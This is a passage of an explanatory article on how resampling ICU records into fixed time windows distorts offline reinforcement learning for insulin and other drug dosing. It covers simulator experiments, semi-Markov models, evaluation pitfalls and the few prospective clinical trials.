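With the doses shifted, the state is a glucose of 150, the action is a higher rate of insulin, and the next state is a glucose of 198. The record seems to show a patient with normal glucose who received more insulin and got worse. The reading of 240 prompted the increase, but the conversion counts it as part of the outcome. The conversion also records the action as 4.6 units per hour, a rate nobody set, because it averages the rate over the four hours.

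The uncorrected record includes the effects of a dose in the patient data that supposedly led to it. The corrected version is better, since the agent at least trains on the kind of information it will have in use. But it makes the high glucose that prompted an insulin dose look like a result of that dose, so an agent that learned from many such records might conclude that insulin raises glucose.

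Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, counted how often this happens. They divided the MIMIC-IV records of 12,238 intensive-care patients on insulin infusions into fixed windows of one to four hours, a procedure called binning, and used the corrected alignment throughout.

They looked for pairs of events in which a nurse or doctor had apparently reacted to a glucose reading:

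| Reading | Response | Pairs | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10.0 mmol/L (180 mg/dL) | Insulin rate raised | 39,342 | 14 minutes |
| Below 3.9 mmol/L (70 mg/dL) | Insulin rate lowered or stopped | 2,049 | 8 minutes |

If both events fall in the same window, binning reverses them. This happened to more than 70% of the pairs, and to more of them as the windows got longer. (The abstract describes the figure as the share of pairs "within the same interval", but every such pair is reversed by definition. It is the share of all the pairs that end up in one window.)

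The figure is about what one would expect from the delays. Two events 14 minutes apart, starting at a random moment, have a 77% chance of falling in the same one-hour window and a 94% chance with a four-hour window. Clinicians respond to dangerous readings within minutes, so with any window of an hour or more, most responses will fall in the same window as the reading. GLUCOSE, the insulin system for heart-surgery patients, also used one-hour steps and MIMIC-IV records, so its training data may contain many reversed pairs.

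Binning also hid many episodes of high and low glucose, because readings of 50 and 150 average to a healthy 100. It merged separate decisions too. If a nurse doubles the insulin rate at 13:00 and halves it again at 14:00, the binned data show one moderate dose and no correction.

### Thirty virtual patients

Hospital records can show that binning distorts the data, but not how much worse the treatment is under the resulting policy. To measure that, Frost and colleagues tried every policy on simulated patients, using the UVA/Padova simulator of type 1 diabetes. *An Insulin Bolus Advisor for Type 1 Diabetes Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the simulator as a set of mathematical models of how the body regulates glucose, how it absorbs meals and insulin, and how a glucose sensor and insulin pump behave.

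The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts the simulator as a substitute for animal studies before a human trial. This does not mean that a dosing policy that does well in the simulator is approved for use on patients.

The team used 30 virtual patients, divided equally among adults, adolescents and children. They used 18 for training, 6 for validation and 6 for testing. Each simulated run lasted up to 48 hours in ten-minute steps. To imitate the irregular timing of real care, the team spaced decisions at random intervals of ten minutes to two hours and held the insulin rate constant between them.

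In place of a doctor, the team trained an agent directly in the simulator. They stopped at a version that was about 70–80% as good as the best one, so that later policies would have room to improve on it. This agent's decisions became the "records", ten million steps in all, and the team prepared them in several ways:

| Version | What the agent sees |
|---|---|
| Unprocessed | Each decision and how long it lasted |
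| Interpolated | A new decision every ten minutes, even when the rate stayed the same |
| Binned | Averages over two or four hours |

They then trained three algorithms on each version: implicit Q-learning, conservative Q-learning and behavioural cloning, which imitates the recorded decisions. They repeated each training run 50 times with different random seeds, far more than most studies in this field.

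Both Q-learning methods clearly beat the original agent when they learned from unprocessed records. Results were worse with interpolated records, worse again with two-hour windows, and worst with four-hour windows, the usual step length in sepsis research. Every policy trained on four-hour windows did worse than the agent it had learned from, and up to 60% worse than policies trained on unprocessed records. Of the policies trained on resampled data, only implicit Q-learning on interpolated records improved on the original agent, and only modestly.

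Retrospective testing hid the failure. The team estimated each policy's value by fitted Q-evaluation on the same version of the records used to train that policy. For unprocessed and interpolated records, the estimates were close to the returns the policies achieved in the simulator. For binned records, the estimates were 1.5 to 3 times as high as the returns achieved. A developer with only the binned records would have estimated a large improvement over current care and might have proposed a trial of a policy that was no better, or worse.

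The study measures performance mainly by total reward, which only partly reflects safety. The reward for each ten-minute step peaks at +51, when glucose is about 112 mg/dL. A step at 45 mg/dL, which is severe hypoglycaemia, loses only about 14, so the reward from one perfect hour more than offsets the loss from three and a half hours at 45 mg/dL. A run is also penalized 10,000 if glucose drops below 10 mg/dL or exceeds 600 mg/dL, but a patient would be in grave danger long before reaching either limit.

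The team therefore also reported the time patients spent between 70 and 180 mg/dL and the share of runs that ended early at those extreme levels. Only policies trained on unprocessed records consistently improved both. A count of episodes below 54 mg/dL, a common threshold for serious hypoglycaemia, would have been more informative about safety than the share of early endings.

The effect could also be smaller in hospitals. The simulated agent receives only glucose, the insulin rate, the time of day and meals, so blurring any one of these removes much of its information. A sepsis agent with 48 variables may be able to recover some of the missing information from the others. The waiting times were also random, whereas doctors return sooner to patients who worry them. Frost and colleagues tested only model-free algorithms, which learn from the records without building a model of the patient.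 The AI Clinician builds one, so the 60% figure does not necessarily apply to it, though a patient model built from reversed events would presumably be wrong as well.

### Keeping the real intervals

A semi-Markov decision process lets the time between decisions vary. In the ordinary Bellman equation, every decision lasts one step. The semi-Markov version adds up the rewards over however many steps the decision lasted, and discounts the future by the same length of time:

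$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{i=0}^{\Delta t-1}\gamma^{i}\,r_{t+i+1}+\gamma^{\Delta t}\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\Bigr]$$

Here Δ*t* is the number of time steps until the next decision, and *r* is the reward at each step in between. With ten-minute steps and γ = 0.99, the discount is 0.99 when the next decision comes after ten minutes and 0.89 when it comes after two hours.

The sum of rewards matters more for safety than the discount does. Suppose an insulin rate is right for the next hour but will cause hypoglycaemia after 90 minutes. An agent trained on interpolated records estimates the value of a high rate as if the rate could always be changed ten minutes later, so its estimate leaves out this danger. In the irregular simulator, a quarter of the waits before the next change are longer than 90 minutes. A semi-Markov agent learns from cases in which nobody returned in time to lower the rate, and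 the harm in those cases reduces its estimate of the high rate's value.

This may be why interpolation did worse than leaving the data alone, even though it keeps every reading at its proper time. But the interpolated policies did worse than expected even when the simulator let them decide every ten minutes. Frost and colleagues suspect that errors build up, because interpolation turns one two-hour infusion into twelve decisions, each of which could lead to a condition that the records don't cover.

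Semi-Markov models are not new or especially hard to use. *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare* (Fatemi, Wu and colleagues, 2022) sets out a formal way to adapt nearly any offline value-estimation method to them, but few developers have used it. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in healthcare and found that 43 had resampled their data into fixed intervals. Of the other seven, three had data that were already regular, three treated irregular visits as evenly spaced, and only one, a 2024 study of warfarin dosing by Petch and colleagues, modelled the real intervals.

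Nurses may check unstable patients every 15 minutes and stable ones every four hours, so the interval between checks indicates how ill the patient is. Random waiting times in a simulator cannot reproduce this. An agent trained on real records will also come to rely on how quickly staff responded on the ward where the records were made. On a ward with fewer nurses, a dose that was safe with a check after 15 minutes may go unadjusted for an hour. A semi-Markov model describes the timing in the records accurately, but developers still have to confirm that the timing is similar where they plan to use the agent.

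### Whether shorter time steps are enough

Many developers will prefer to keep fixed steps and shorten them. Sun and Tang's experiments with steps of one to eight hours, all with corrected alignment, offer some evidence on whether this helps. Policies with different step lengths make different kinds of decision, so to make them comparable, Sun and Tang first defined fluid doses per hour, which gave each dose level the same meaning at every step length.

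To test an eight-hour policy on two-hour records, they repeated each recommended dose four times. To test a one-hour policy on four-hour records, they had to assume that its first dose continued for all four hours, since the records contained no information about the patient in between. This assumption puts short-step policies at a disadvantage, because the main point of a shorter step is to let the dose change more often.

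Policies with one-hour and two-hour steps did best overall, but only when the team estimated the clinicians' behaviour in advance and kept that estimate fixed. The pattern was different when a neural network learned the clinicians' behaviour alongside the policy.

These comparisons also use weighted importance sampling, which gets less reliable as steps get shorter. An 80-hour stay has 10 eight-hour steps or 80 one-hour steps, and the method multiplies together one ratio per step. If the policy is 10% more likely than clinicians to choose each recorded dose, the patient's weight is 2.6 with eight-hour steps and about 2,000 with one-hour steps. Sun and Tang capped the weights to control this. Shortening the steps to match real care more closely can therefore make a policy harder to evaluate from records.

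Shorter steps also give only limited help with reversed events, because even one-hour windows reverse most of the pairs in the insulin records. Separating a reading from a response 14 minutes later would require a window shorter than 14 minutes, and windows that short introduce the problems of interpolation. For drugs that clinicians adjust within minutes, recording the actual decision times seems better than looking for an ideal window.

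### Three trials with patients

A prospective trial avoids these errors because the system has to act on the information available at the time. Such trials are rare. Of the 50 studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, 45 tested their policies only on old records, two used a simulated environment, and three ran a trial with people. External validation at another hospital, as in the VentPilot study, is still a test on old records.

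The three trials covered very different treatments:

| Trial | Treatment | Drug dosing? |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues (2023) | Electrical stimulation of the brain for Parkinson's disease | No |
| RL-DITR (2023) | Insulin for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes | Yes |
| Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026) | Rehabilitation for incontinence after prostate surgery | No |

*Reinforcement Learning–Based Digital Therapeutic Intervention for Postprostatectomy Incontinence* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot of a system that adapts rehabilitation to each patient. The usual treatment consists of pelvic floor exercises and bladder diaries, which patients often fail to keep up. A poor recommendation might waste a patient's time or slow recovery but is unlikely to be fatal within an hour, so the pilot has little bearing on the safety of vasopressor or insulin doses.

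The insulin trial is much closer to the systems discussed here. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (2023) describes RL-DITR, which learns to dose insulin by interacting with a model of the patient. The researchers tested it in stages, from simulation to hospital use. In one stage, it controlled glucose better than junior and intermediate-level physicians, as judged by its dosing error (1.18 units on average) and by reviewers who did not know who had chosen each dose.

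They then used the system to treat 16 patients with type 2 diabetes in a single-arm trial, which has no comparison group. Average daily glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L (about 200 to 155 mg/dL), which met the researchers' preset target. No patient had severe hypoglycaemia or high glucose with ketosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood.

This is the best evidence among the 50 studies that a dosing policy learned from hospital records can work on real patients, but the fall in glucose does not show that the system did better than doctors would have. Patients with high glucose usually improve in hospital anyway, because staff control their meals and give insulin regularly. Glucose also tends to fall after an unusually high starting value, whatever the treatment. The patients did not know how the trial team chose their doses, which limits the effect of their expectations. Only a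 comparison group, however, could separate the system's effect from that of ordinary hospital care.

The safety result is encouraging but weak because it rests on few cases, as with a small set of hazard scenarios. None of the 16 patients had a severe event, but the true rate could still be as high as 17%. Researchers would learn more from a trial of this size by measuring milder hypoglycaemia, which is far more common and often comes before a severe episode.

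Insulin on a general ward is also a favourable case. Staff measure glucose several times a day and give insulin at set times, often around meals. RL-DITR divides the day into seven periods, according to Frost and colleagues' review. These periods probably fit the ward routine much better than four-hour windows fit the treatment of septic shock. Success with scheduled insulin doses is therefore weak evidence that a policy could safely adjust a vasopressor that acts within a minute or two.

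### What a larger trial would need

A silent trial can catch some errors before anyone follows the system's advice. The system receives live data and produces recommendations that nobody on the ward sees. The team later prepares the same patients' data the way it prepared the training data, runs the system again, and compares the two sets of recommendations. If they differ, the training data probably contained measurements that the live system did not have in time. A silent trial can't show whether the advice would have helped, because clinicians treated the patients without seeing it.

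The next step is a randomised trial, in which chance decides which patients' clinicians see the recommendations. The two groups then differ only by luck at the start, which deals with the confounding that no analysis of records can rule out. If the system lowered mortality from 22.5% to 20.5%, a trial would need about 13,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The simulations of corrected alignment suggest roughly this effect, if their 8–10% is a relative reduction. Trials that measure hypoglycaemia or time in the target range can be much smaller, which is another reason to start with insulin.

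Trials of decision support should also record how clinicians responded to each recommendation. If the system recommends 50 dangerous doses and clinicians reject them all, no patient is harmed and the trial looks safe, but a busier or less experienced team might have accepted some of those doses. Researchers should therefore save every recommendation, including the rejected ones, and have independent clinicians review them, so that the judgment of the system's safety doesn't depend on which clinicians were on duty.
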